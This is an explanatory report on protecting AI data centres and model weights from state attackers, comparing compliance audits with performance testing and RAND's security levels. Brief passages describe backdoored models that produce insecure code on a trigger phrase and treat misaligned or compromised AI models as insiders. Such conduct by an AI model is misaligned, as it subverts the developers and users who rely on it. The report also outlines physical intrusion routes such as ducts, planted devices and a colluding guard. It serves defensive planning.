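# Physical security of AI data centres against state attackers: from compliance checks to tested performance

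## What is being protected, and two ways to judge the protection

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. Its physical security keeps the wrong people and objects away from those machines, and includes fences, walls, doors, cameras, guards, searches, and rules about who may enter and with whom. Power stations, bank vaults and weapons laboratories need the same measures, but the models in a data centre are an unusual asset because a thief can copy them in full and leave the originals in place.

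### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. To train a model, a developer runs a very large amount of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and adjusts billions of these numbers until the output is useful. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, from models whose developers keep the weights private. Only private weights need guarding, and the models that use them are more capable on average.

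In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND focused on securing the weights because they are the product of everything a developer spends on a model. It compared reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with the cost of having a model produce a thousand tokens (word fragments, about four for every three English words), which was less than half a cent. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy of GPT-4. These prices are old, but the gap has not closed. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

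To use a copy, a thief needs only computing hardware, which a state can supply, and the architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers connect. RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief does not need the training data, the source code or the research staff. Most of the safeguards do not apply to a stolen copy, because a company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts only when the model runs on its own servers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes a thief who removes the remaining safeguards and redistributes the model at scale.

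Nobody can undo the theft of model weights, because recovering a stolen drive does not rule out other copies. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about deliberate releases, noting that a hosting site can take a model down but anyone who has already downloaded it keeps it. They think stolen weights would carry similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations.

Few such losses are publicly known. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a break-in at a data centre. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. This is weak evidence that states have not stolen any, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the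 vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

### Where the weights sit

Physical protection suits model weights better than it suits most secrets, because somebody can in principle list every machine that holds them. The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or beats the best of its time) are files that run to terabytes. By contrast, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes the ideas behind a model as scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of them can be passed on in a brief conversation.

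Copies of a model's weights exist in many places. Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, describes several tiers of storage, from fast disks inside the servers to large shared stores. Before a model can run, its weights have to move from storage, usually through a server's main memory, into the memory packaged with the accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. Training adds checkpoints, which are saved states that let a run resume after a breakdown. Guo and Tomlinson report hardware failures daily, sometimes hourly, at sites of this density, so operators save checkpoints often. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Backups add more copies, and some copies are kept outside the data centre. In *Security*,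 a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker noted that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to end the practice.

Whether a copy of the weights is encrypted matters as well as where it is. A drive of encrypted weights is of little use without the key, so whoever guards the weights also has to guard the key, which is only a few dozen bytes long. In the accelerator, the weights ordinarily have to be unencrypted because the chip calculates with them. An attacker who wants to take them from there needs a running machine, because the accelerator's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

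A model's large file size makes it harder to steal over a network but hardly any harder to carry out of the building. In a hypothetical example, sending a 2-terabyte model over an outgoing link limited to 1 megabyte a second would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, which gives the defender a fair chance of noticing. A drive that holds the same model fits in a pocket. Physical security therefore matters more as a developer tightens its network limits.

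### Who is in the building

Many AI developers rent the data centres that hold their models, either from a cloud company or in a colocation site, where several companies rent space for their servers in one operator's building. On an ordinary day, such a site contains the operator's engineers and managers, guards (often from a contractor), the tenants' staff and visitors, technicians who swap failed parts, and vendors' engineers who service the chillers, generators, fire systems and servers. Another company may own the land and building and have its own agents and inspectors. Cleaners and delivery drivers also come and go, and construction crews do too if the site is still growing.

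Few of these people have permission to read the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have it, and some wanted the number cut to the low tens. Restricting permission gives limited protection, however, because a technician who opens a server to change a part needs no account on it, and at a site with daily failures such repairs are routine. In a shared building, the developer may also have no say in who guards the corridor or who rents the next cage. Guo and Tomlinson confine their draft to the computing environment and leave the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling plant, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort.

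### Copying, altering, stopping

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) addresses state attackers by setting out goals and possible losses before any technical controls. An attacker who reaches the machines can copy the model's weights, alter the model or the hardware, or destroy or disable the site. These three losses correspond to the standard objectives of information security (confidentiality, integrity and availability). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for sites that face the most capable states, adopts these objectives for the models and the research behind them.

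Copying the model is the main concern, because it is the loss that nobody can reverse. The thief also gains most when the owner does not notice and goes on training and selling the model. The protection therefore has to work before the copy leaves, including against people who are authorised to be in the room.

An attacker who alters something also wants to go unnoticed, but here the defender may be able to undo the change. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide attacks on a model into sabotage, which makes it perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker, for instance by producing insecure code when it meets a trigger phrase. They expect such attacks to come mainly through poisoned training data, which requires no visit to the site, but a visitor can tamper with equipment. If staff find the change later, they can replace the machine and restore a clean copy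 of the model, provided they have one. Seals, inspections and comparison with a trusted baseline are therefore more useful here than thick walls.

An attacker who wants to destroy a data centre needs neither secrecy nor a way out, and may not have to enter, since power and cooling equipment often stands outdoors. The natural defences are distance, spare capacity and copies in other places. Banerjee and Aarne think market forces protect availability well, because outages cost revenue, but that argument applies better to breakdowns than to a deliberate attack by a state. Protecting a model against destruction can also make it easier to steal, as when a second copy of the weights is kept in another city.

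A site may have to plan for more than one of these. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, lists both theft and sabotage among the things China or Russia may attempt. Thiergart and colleagues apply one selection of the US government's building rules for secret material to sites where the only concern is theft of weights and keys, and another to sites where sabotage is also a concern.

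### A door, judged twice

Evaluators can judge whether a site's protection is good enough in two ways. In compliance-based security, they check whether the site has the listed controls and follows them. In performance-based security, they estimate how likely the whole system is to defeat a specified attacker.

In a compliance check of the door to a server hall, an auditor finds the door on the list of controlled entrances, sees that it has a lock, confirms that the system logs every opening, and passes it on all three points. In a performance assessment, an engineer uses tests on that type of door to estimate how long it would delay two people with a stated set of tools, and gets six minutes (the figures in this example are invented). Both descriptions can be true of the same door, but only the engineer's helps predict what would happen in an attack.

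Whether six minutes of delay is enough depends on the rest of the system. Detection means noticing an intruder, delay means slowing the intruder down, and response means getting a force there that can stop the intruder. If an alarm sounds as the intruders start on the door, the auditor ticks the same boxes whether the guards need four minutes to arrive or ten. But guards who need four minutes arrive before the intruders get through the door, while guards who need ten arrive when the intruders have already been inside for four minutes.

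Compliance checks are still useful. They are comparatively cheap, they let customers compare sites, and they catch neglect. A site judged on performance still needs a checklist, because a door built to delay attackers for six minutes provides no delay if someone has propped it open.

Problems arise when people treat a compliance checklist as a measure of how strong the protection is. Bengio and colleagues define an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation conforms to standards, policies or procedures. This definition does not address whether those standards suit the attacker. Guo and Tomlinson add that traditional audits cover only single points in time. In a separate study of sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND found that a working compliance regime depends on capable leadership, security requirements, verification and enforcement. A regime could have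 all four and still verify the wrong thing if whoever wrote the requirements had no particular attacker in mind.

### RAND's five security levels

Most of the field uses a scale from RAND's 2024 study that draws on both approaches. It defines each security level (SL) by the attackers that a system should stop, and lists suggested measures for each level. A matching scale, OC1 to OC5, grades the attackers.

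| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Physical measures for the weights, added level by level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The ordinary data centres of cloud providers |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Guards; entry for authorised people only; restricted and logged visits |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times; frequent sweeps for intruders and routine sweeps for unauthorised devices |
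| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level groups | More guarding, by people and electronic systems; meticulous logs of all access; no devices near the equipment |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Still more guarding; supervision of everyone who enters; rigorous device inspections; most communication disabled in hardware |

Expert judgement links the definitions, which are about performance, to the lists of measures, which read like compliance checks. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an operation of the highest class. The lists call for "more guarding" without giving a number of guards or a response time. RAND acknowledges that the lists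 are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it uses weaker wording for the higher levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

In 2024 RAND also held that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about one kind of site, a purpose-built facility that runs finished models. According to the paper, builders could make one today from proven technology if users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

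When a site has to earn its security level by performance, the order of work matters. The people specifying the site first write down which attacker it must stop, then calculate whether that attacker would finish before the guards arrive. This calculation assumes that the intruder sets off an alarm, so they next have to limit covert access by insiders, hidden devices or tampered equipment. The builder has a target only after these steps, and only tests of the finished site, with its real guards on duty, can show whether it meets that target. Some attackers will remain beyond any company's means or legal powers, so the company and the government have to agree on who deals with which threats.

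## What a commercial certificate does and does not show

A developer that rents space for its servers can rarely inspect every candidate site in depth, so it asks the operators for certificates and audit reports. Each document is based on a list of controls, which are individual safeguards or rules that an auditor can check. How much the document shows about security against a state attacker depends on which controls are listed and how the auditor checked them.

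### Five schemes

SOC 2 is, strictly speaking, a report rather than a certificate. An accounting firm examines an organisation against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, one of which requires it to restrict physical access to its facilities to authorised people. The organisation decides how to meet that criterion, and the auditor tests the controls it chose. A type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date. A type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period of months and lists the auditor's tests and results, so anyone who obtains the full report can see which tests failed.

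ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To earn the certificate, an organisation assesses its own risks, selects controls to treat them, and shows that it keeps this process going. It compares its selection with an annex, which lists 93 controls in the 2022 edition. Fourteen are physical, ranging from perimeters and entry to cabling and equipment disposal. An organisation can leave one out if it gives a reason.

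ISO/IEC 22237, which was developed from the European EN 50600 series, deals with data centres as buildings. Designers assign each space a protection class, and higher classes have stricter requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, the part on security covers protection against unauthorised access, fires that start inside the data centre, and other events that would lower the level of protection. The stated scope excludes electromagnetic compatibility (whether equipment disturbs other equipment) and does not mention attackers.

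TIA-942, a standard from the US Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), rates data centres from 1 to 4. The rating mostly reflects how well a site keeps running through faults and maintenance, though the requirements also cover physical security. TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards* argues for industry standards in general but concedes that no single standard covers every scenario.

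FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. It draws on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls with a family for physical and environmental protection (PE). The basic entry control, PE-3, requires an organisation to check authorisation at entry and exit points, log access, escort visitors in circumstances the organisation defines, and keep track of keys, according to the summary in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 PE-3*. Open Security Architecture's online copy of the catalogue lists stronger options, including round-the-clock guards, tamper protection and physical barriers. The number of controls a service needs depends on the harm its loss would cause, which the government grades as low, moderate or high. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the catalogue binds contractors through federal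 purchasing rules as well as FedRAMP.

| Scheme | Who assesses | Evidence | How often | Attacker the building must withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm | Documents, interviews, observation, samples of records | Usually every year | None; the organisation identifies its own risks |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body, normally an accredited one | Risk assessment, policies, interviews, records, visits | Three-year certificate with yearly surveillance audits | None; the organisation identifies its own risks |
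| ISO/IEC 22237 and EN 50600 | Private certification bodies, on a voluntary basis | Design documents, inspection of the building | Depends on the body | None in the scope of the security part |
| TIA-942 | Independent assessment bodies | Drawings, inspection of the finished site | Typically a three-year certificate with yearly checks | None; the rating centres on availability |
| SP 800-53 through FedRAMP | An independent assessor that FedRAMP recognises | Documents, interviews, tests of controls | Usually every year, with a selection of controls | None; the controls follow from the harm of a loss |

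None of the five schemes specifies an attacker that the building must stop. A developer can name a foreign intelligence service in its ISO/IEC 27001 risk assessment and build accordingly, but its certificate will look the same as that of a firm that planned only for burglars.

In *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), by contrast, the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) tells owners to work out first how threats, including states and terrorists, would reach their site. It recommends one set of principles against forcible attack and another against espionage. It also accepts that a commercial site's level of security should meet customers' expectations. Customers who expect only a certificate will therefore tend to get a site that aims for one. NPSA advises customers to get details of a site's security, under a non-disclosure agreement, when they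 invite bids.

Anyone who relies on a certificate should also check whose building it covers. A developer that rents a server hall can leave the hall out of its own SOC 2 report and refer to the operator's, and a cloud service that seeks FedRAMP approval can inherit the physical controls of the provider whose infrastructure it uses. This is legitimate, since tenants have no reason to repeat the same audit, but a developer's clean report may therefore contain no evidence about any building. Even the operator's own assessments may not cover what a tenant needs. The US Department of Homeland Security reported in the CIO Council's *FDCEA Compliance Report* (2025) that independent assessors regularly cover physical security at its commercial colocation sites, but that some of those sites may still not fully meet the government's risk-management process for buildings.

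### An audit of one vestibule

An entrance vestibule, or mantrap, is a small space between two doors that never open at the same time. It prevents tailgating, where a stranger follows an authorised person through a door before it closes. NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced on myctrl.tools, describes fully automatic vestibules and ones where a guard controls how many people enter. Some vestibules have sensors that detect a second person. *Data center security* (Ascierto and Traver, 2021), a report for the data centre advisory body Uptime Institute, includes such sensors among its measures for securing a building.

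SP 800-53 covers vestibules in control PE-3(8). As given in the Aerospace Corporation's *PE-3(8)*, the control requires an organisation to employ vestibules at locations it defines itself. None of NIST's standard baselines include this control, so an operator adopts it by choice or because a customer requires it.

Suppose an operator fills the blank with "main entrance" and an assessor comes to check (the figures in this example are invented). The assessor reads the operator's policy, floor plans and maintenance records, and interviews the people responsible for the building. An assessor's handbook from O'Reilly sets out the same steps, examining documents and interviewing staff, for the general policy on physical protection. At the entrance, the assessor opens the outer door, confirms that the inner one stays locked until the outer one closes, and perhaps asks a colleague to try to follow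 a badge-holder through. Finally, the assessor draws 25 of the 40,000 entries in the year's log and compares each with the list of people who had permission that day. All 25 match, and the operator passes.

The customer can have some influence over how thorough an assessment is. NIST describes its assessment procedures for SP 800-171, a related standard, as flexible, and says their rigour depends on the depth and coverage the customer defines.

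A sample of 25 entries is good at finding common faults. If one entry in ten lacked permission, the chance of drawing 25 clean entries would be 0.9 to the power of 25, or about 7%, so the assessor would notice the problem about 93% of the time. But if a spy used the entrance once in the year, the chance that the sample would include that entry is 25 in 40,000, or 1 in 1,600. Even if it did, the record would probably look correct, because a competent spy arrives with valid permission.

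After the audit, the customer knows that the vestibule exists, its doors worked on the day of the visit, the staff know the procedure, and the routine records are in order. The customer learns much less about how the vestibule and staff would perform in an attack.

### What a pass leaves unmeasured

The control does not cover how long the doors would withstand an attack. A vestibule made of office glass and one made of steel both pass because both prevent tailgating. The assessor may confirm that forcing a door sounds an alarm in the guard room and is logged, but would need a separate exercise to find out how soon the guards would reach the vestibule and whether they could stop the people in it.

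A guard who operates the vestibule can also collude with an intruder by letting two people through and logging only one. An assessor who compares the log with the permissions will find nothing wrong, because the guard wrote the log. Sampling more entries would not help, because there is no independent record to compare them with.

The assessor also checks the locations that the operator named, but an intruder can choose others. Ascierto and Traver give the example of an intruder who gets past a biometric reader by throwing a brick through a plain window or using a hostage as a "human key". NPSA warns that data centres have unusually extensive cooling systems, with vents, ducts and wastewater channels that may be large enough for a person. Someone inside could also use a smaller duct to pass material, such as a drive full of model weights, out of a secure area and avoid the checks at the door.

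Some failures come from how a system is installed. GSA, the agency that manages US federal property, reported that electronic access-control systems at federal sites were widely misconfigured, even when the products came from the government's approved list. It attributed this to the lack of any formal method for assessing such systems in operation. A few years later, in its draft *PACS Assessment Toolkit* (2021), GSA reported that there was still no such method and offered a form for installers to check their own configuration. A careful site audit could catch such faults, so the episode is an argument against relying on product approvals more than against audits.

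Somebody has to try to break in to find the other weaknesses. SP 800-53 offers this kind of test as an option under CA-8, its general penetration testing control. NIST moved it there from PE-3, the physical access control, according to *PE-3 Physical Access Control*, an unofficial copy of the text. A customer who asks only about the physical controls may therefore never hear whether anyone has tested them this way. RAND does not call for penetration testing of physical access until SL3. According to Ascierto and Traver, operators of the largest cloud, internet and financial data centres routinely hire specialists to evade their security. Sometimes a customer or another department hires the testers, which makes them harder for the site's staff to detect. Ascierto and Traver caution against letting these tests become a box-checking exercise for auditors.

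### The case for certification

Certification works well for most customers of most data centres. A bank choosing among forty sites can use audits against a common list to rule out the worst. It can also make certification a condition of its contract, so that it can demand repairs or leave if the operator loses its certificate. One audit can serve every tenant in the building, whereas a performance assessment needs specialists and produces results that the operator has good reason to keep secret. Annual audits also steadily remove ordinary faults that would help a spy as much as a burglar, such as unlocked cages, unescorted visitors and former employees' badges that still open doors.

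Common requirements also give builders who are new to data centres a starting point. The Security Industry Association (2025) warns that without them, people apply assumptions from retail or warehousing to buildings with quite different needs.

The industry's record on sabotage is better evidence that ordinary protection suits ordinary threats than that it would withstand a state attacker. Ascierto and Traver report that in 27 years of collecting incident reports, the Uptime Institute had not recorded a single data centre outage due to sabotage, and they regard the lack of incidents as a sign of success. The figure dates from 2021 and counts only outages, so it would not include a theft that left the machines running. They also allow that unauthorised actions could have caused some of the outages recorded as human error.

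A recent US government case suggests that security requirements may go unmet without regular checks. The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 led to minimum requirements for federal data centres, including physical security. MeriTalk's *GAO Asks Congress to Revisit Federal Data Center Law* (2026) reports that a Government Accountability Office audit found only 4 of 21 agencies had fully addressed the requirements for information and physical security. Those requirements expired on 30 September 2026, and the provisions of the law behind them expired the next day.

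Before the rules expired, the head of a security company argued in TechRadar's *We're building the most critical infrastructure of our lifetimes* that private builders measure themselves against the government's minimum. He wrote that without an assessment framework, they can cut physical security during procurement to save time or money, and no compliance flag will alert anyone. He has an interest in selling more security, and the agencies fell short even while the rules were in force, though it took an audit to discover this.

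RAND gives compliance a similarly limited role. Implementing SP 800-171, NIST's requirements for contractors that hold sensitive government information, is one of dozens of measures it lists for SL3.

### Two gap analyses for AI

The case for certification is strongest in the settings the standards were written for. The Foundation for American Innovation examined where widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, do not fit a site that trains frontier models and has a single owner and tenant. It considers the standards effective in the environments they were designed for, and regards many of their controls as still foundational for traditional data centres and company IT.

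Five of the six main gaps it found concern computing:

- Most traffic in a training cluster runs between the machines, where tools that inspect traffic at the edge of the network do not see it.
- The systems with which staff manage the servers remotely can spread one compromise across the whole cluster.
- Chips and their built-in software come from so few vendors that buyers have little power to demand better security.
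- The standards do not adequately cover the protection of checkpoints.
- Monitoring tools that work in an ordinary company may not keep up with the volume of data.

The sixth gap is physical. The foundation argues that protecting the building and the systems that control its power and cooling matters more when the attacker is a state. It adds that data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations, the signals that leak from equipment, outside classified sites. None of the six gaps concerns how long a wall would withstand an attack or how quickly guards would arrive.

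As an interim remedy, the foundation recommends starting from the SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay, a set of adjustments for a particular use. It also wants standards to define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets. This could also help with physical audits, because auditors are more likely to overlook a room that holds checkpoints if nobody has listed checkpoints as assets to protect.

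Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft for NIST (SP 800-239) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay. Its terms can mislead a reader looking for advice on buildings. For example, its "access zone" is the network gateway for users' requests and outside data, not a physical entrance. None of the draft's fourteen headings on threats and challenges is about break-ins. Under supply chains, it describes states that target components to plant backdoors. A short passage on insiders covers employees, contractors and administrators who abuse their access, and adds that autonomous AI agents are now insiders too. The draft proposes measures for computing and its oversight, such as stricter authentication, encryption during processing, and human approval of critical actions.

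The draft does not cover the building, which Guo and Tomlinson leave to a separate effort, so an operator that follows it in full will have done nothing about its doors or guards. They say that AI data centre security lacks established standards and best practices. In late August, NIST's publication page still listed only the July draft, and the comment period ran until 25 September 2026.

Work on the missing part has started. The agenda for NIST's July 2026 workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*, included facility construction, physical security and personnel security. IAPS has recommended that NIST work with the defence and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency's AI centre and industry to write a standard for AI data centres.

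### What a better checklist could mend

According to RAND, whoever writes that standard must decide how flexible to make it. An organisation can follow a framework that is too flexible and remain insecure, because the instructions are not concrete enough. If the framework is too prescriptive, the organisation may focus on the predefined requirements and neglect its own needs. RAND thinks flexibility is reasonable when a company is responsible mainly for its own finances, but less suitable when the public would also bear the loss, because companies left to themselves form very different ideas of what good security requires.

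The vestibule control could fail in both ways. As written, it lets the operator put a vestibule only at the one entrance everybody already watches. A stricter version might require one at every entrance to the server hall, but an operator could then spend its money on vestibules and leave a duct behind the hall open. Government standards run the same risk, since ICD 705, the US directive for rooms that hold intelligence material, is also prescriptive.

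Better lists of requirements could fix many of these shortfalls. A standard could require operators to screen ducts, control emanations and name the attackers they have prepared for. It could also require a door that has resisted a stated set of tools for a stated time, rather than just a door. Audits cover only single points in time, which could be partly remedied by what Guo and Tomlinson call verification by design, or building continuous monitoring and compliance checks into the data centre from the start. Staff would then learn within seconds that someone had propped a door open, but not how long the door would resist an attack when closed.

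Other shortfalls are inherent in auditing. Auditors depend on the organisation's cooperation and on records that its own staff produce, so a dishonest employee can distort the evidence. They also judge controls one at a time, whereas an intruder meets them in sequence. A strong door and a fast guard force can each pass the audit but fail to stop an intruder if the alarm sounds only after the door has been breached. An attacker can also read a published standard and look for what it omits.

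A standard could require the operator to stage a mock attack and show that the guards arrived in time, and an auditor could confirm that the exercise took place. The exercise would then provide the evidence of protection, but only against the kind of attacker specified beforehand.

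## Writing down the attacker the site must withstand

A team staging a mock attack and an engineer calculating how long a wall must hold both need to know how many attackers to assume, what they may carry, and whether one of the site's guards is secretly helping them. Nuclear sites record these assumptions in a design basis threat, the written description of the attacker that a site must be built to defeat. For AI data centres, most of the field starts from RAND's scale of operational capacity, which is less detailed.

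### OC4 and OC5

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* grades an operation by the people, skill, time, money and existing access behind it. State operations fall into the top two categories. OC3, a lower category, is included here for comparison.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | What they already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure for cyberattacks; the insider has less money and skill but real access |
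| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The figures are rough ceilings, and each category includes the abilities of those below it. RAND estimates that the most capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and reserves OC5 for the few operations those nations care about most. The budgets understate what a state can do because each covers a single operation, and a state that already owns a technique can reuse it for far less than it cost to develop.

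The draft SL5 standard adopts OC5 almost word for word. Thiergart and colleagues repeat its 1,000 people, years of work and $1 billion, but while RAND's study dealt only with theft of the weights, the draft also covers states that want to stop a rival from having the model. The draft's main use case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, when rivals would have the strongest reasons to steal the model or sabotage the work. It also treats a misaligned or compromised AI model as a kind of insider, though this version has no measures specific to that threat.

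These definitions help a company decide how seriously to take security, but an architect cannot design a site from them. Most of the 1,000 people in an OC5 operation would never go near the site, because they would be writing software, studying the staff, renting offices and forging papers. The definition does not indicate how many would attack in person or what equipment they would bring. The draft's threat model lists physical intrusion among six attack vectors without specifying its scale.

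### Seven physical attack vectors

RAND's study deals more directly with physical security. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, and seven of them involve unauthorised physical access. The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for every category of attacker.

| Physical attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the sensitive machines themselves | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
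| Planting a portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reaching equipment kept elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting past entry controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating the hardware's own physical protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Break-in by armed attackers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get the weights, even if other steps remain.

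The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with commonplace security, roughly SL1. If an attack involved defeating a particular defence, such as an access control system, they assumed the company had it. The score of 4 for an OC5 armed break-in therefore applies to a raid on an ordinary company. A hardened site with armed guards should do better, but the scores don't measure how much better.

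The scores also depend on whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. This probably explains why military takeover gets only a 2 at OC5. A major army could occupy an ordinary office building, but few states would start an open conflict to get a model. A threat statement based on the scores should treat ability and willingness separately, because a state's willingness can change in a week, while its abilities change over years.

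Portable devices are the one physical method that amateurs have a real chance of using, and the devices' score does not rise between OC3 and OC5. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. Sites therefore need to control small objects whichever attacker they plan for. In the last four rows, only states score above 1. The table shows this pattern for nine of the 38 attack vectors (RAND's text counts eight), and four of the nine are physical.

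RAND used the scores to assign security measures to security levels. A measure generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it defends against, so defences against armed break-in start at SL4. Applied strictly, this rule would require an SL5 site to withstand a military takeover, which no company can do. RAND did not apply it strictly, and adjusted the lists through further rounds of consultation.

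Each score covers one attempt, and a determined state can try again. Suppose a site's security limits each covert operation to a 5% chance of success, and the site faces ten independent attempts over its lifetime (both figures are invented). The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The scores for state attackers on buildings are also among the least certain in the study. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The rest were six government and six industry specialists in information security, four independent AI experts and two experts on insiders. None of these groups specialises in protecting buildings, although some of the government staff may have done that work. Most interviewees commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass"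 of their opinions rather than an average. Answers about physical access varied widely, and for every kind of attack, interviewees disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. They largely agreed, however, that insiders are a significant risk.

### What states have done

There is also evidence for planning against physical attack besides those scores. RAND listed an attack if it found a real example, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to non-public cases. The vast majority of the 38 attacks on the list have been used in practice. Several well-documented operations outside the AI industry also show how states get into guarded places.

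In 1984, American investigators found electronic implants in IBM typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Soviet Union had altered 16 machines in an operation that ran for about eight years. The implants recorded what the typists wrote and sent it out by radio. Locks and guards could not keep the implants out, because the embassy's own staff had carried the typewriters inside.

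The United States has used similar methods. A 2010 NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden describes how staff intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installed implants, and sent the packages on. RAND also cites a press report that US agencies planned to place millions of physical and digital implants.

Other operations required people at or near the target. In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran at night, cut open safes and removed about half a ton of documents and discs on Iran's nuclear programme. Israeli officials later told reporters that the team knew when the morning guards would arrive and had allowed about six and a half hours for the job. Iran dismissed the documents as fabricated. That April, Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers. Their hired car, parked beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition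 of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, held equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network.

These cases are good evidence for planning against altered equipment, covert entry and eavesdropping from outside the fence. They are much weaker evidence for planning against an armed raid, since nobody fired a shot in any of them. The targets were diplomatic posts, an archive, an international body and buyers of network equipment, so applying the lesson to a commercial data centre is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one if states come to value model weights as highly as nuclear secrets. The sample is also skewed because it leaves out operations that nobody discovered.

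The most direct public claim about US data centres comes from a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on the security implications of AI. The brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris wrote it after a year of research. They visited a top US technology company's data centre with former special forces members who specialise in cyberespionage, and spoke to national security officials, data centre operators and former staff of AI developers. Perrigo described a redacted version of the report for TIME in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

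The Harrises had heard of two attacks. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a top company's AI data centre. The other, an attempt on a particular component, would have put the site out of action for months if it had succeeded. The report also describes a method of sabotage that would cost as little as $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, partly because spare parts come from China and have long waiting lists. Edouard Harris warned that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because their owners cannot retrofit the security they need.

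The evidence is too thin to support the headline. One site visit cannot show that every data centre is vulnerable. The accounts of the two attacks come from unnamed people and, as Perrigo relays them, include no company, date or culprit. They do not establish whether the stolen property included weights or whether anyone entered the building. The $20,000 method is redacted, so outsiders cannot check its cost or effect. When a former OpenAI researcher criticised the company, OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an independent expert Perrigo consulted, agreed that US AI firms are badly matched against Chinese attackers, but his example was criminals who hacked the chip company Nvidia. The report is a good reason for a threat assessment to include parts that are hard to replace, but it is of little use for deciding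 how many attackers to expect.

### Why "nation states" is not a target

Many documents on AI security only name the type of attacker. The summary of the Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis, for example, describes the threat as highly motivated and capable nation-state actors and sophisticated insiders. This is a fair description for a policy paper, but a builder cannot act on the requirement "secure against nation states".

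The phrase "state attackers" covers very different kinds of attacker. A state can bribe a cleaner, post a parcel, send commandos or launch a missile, and the measures that stop one do little about the others. A door that delays two people with hand tools for six minutes may delay a team with explosives for only a few seconds. Every building will fail against some attack a state could mount, as the 2026 drone strikes on data centres showed, so the claim that a site can withstand state attackers is false if taken literally.

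A test also cannot settle whether a site meets the requirement. If a mock attack succeeds, the operator can object that no state would have tried it that way. If it fails, a critic can object that a real state would have sent more people.

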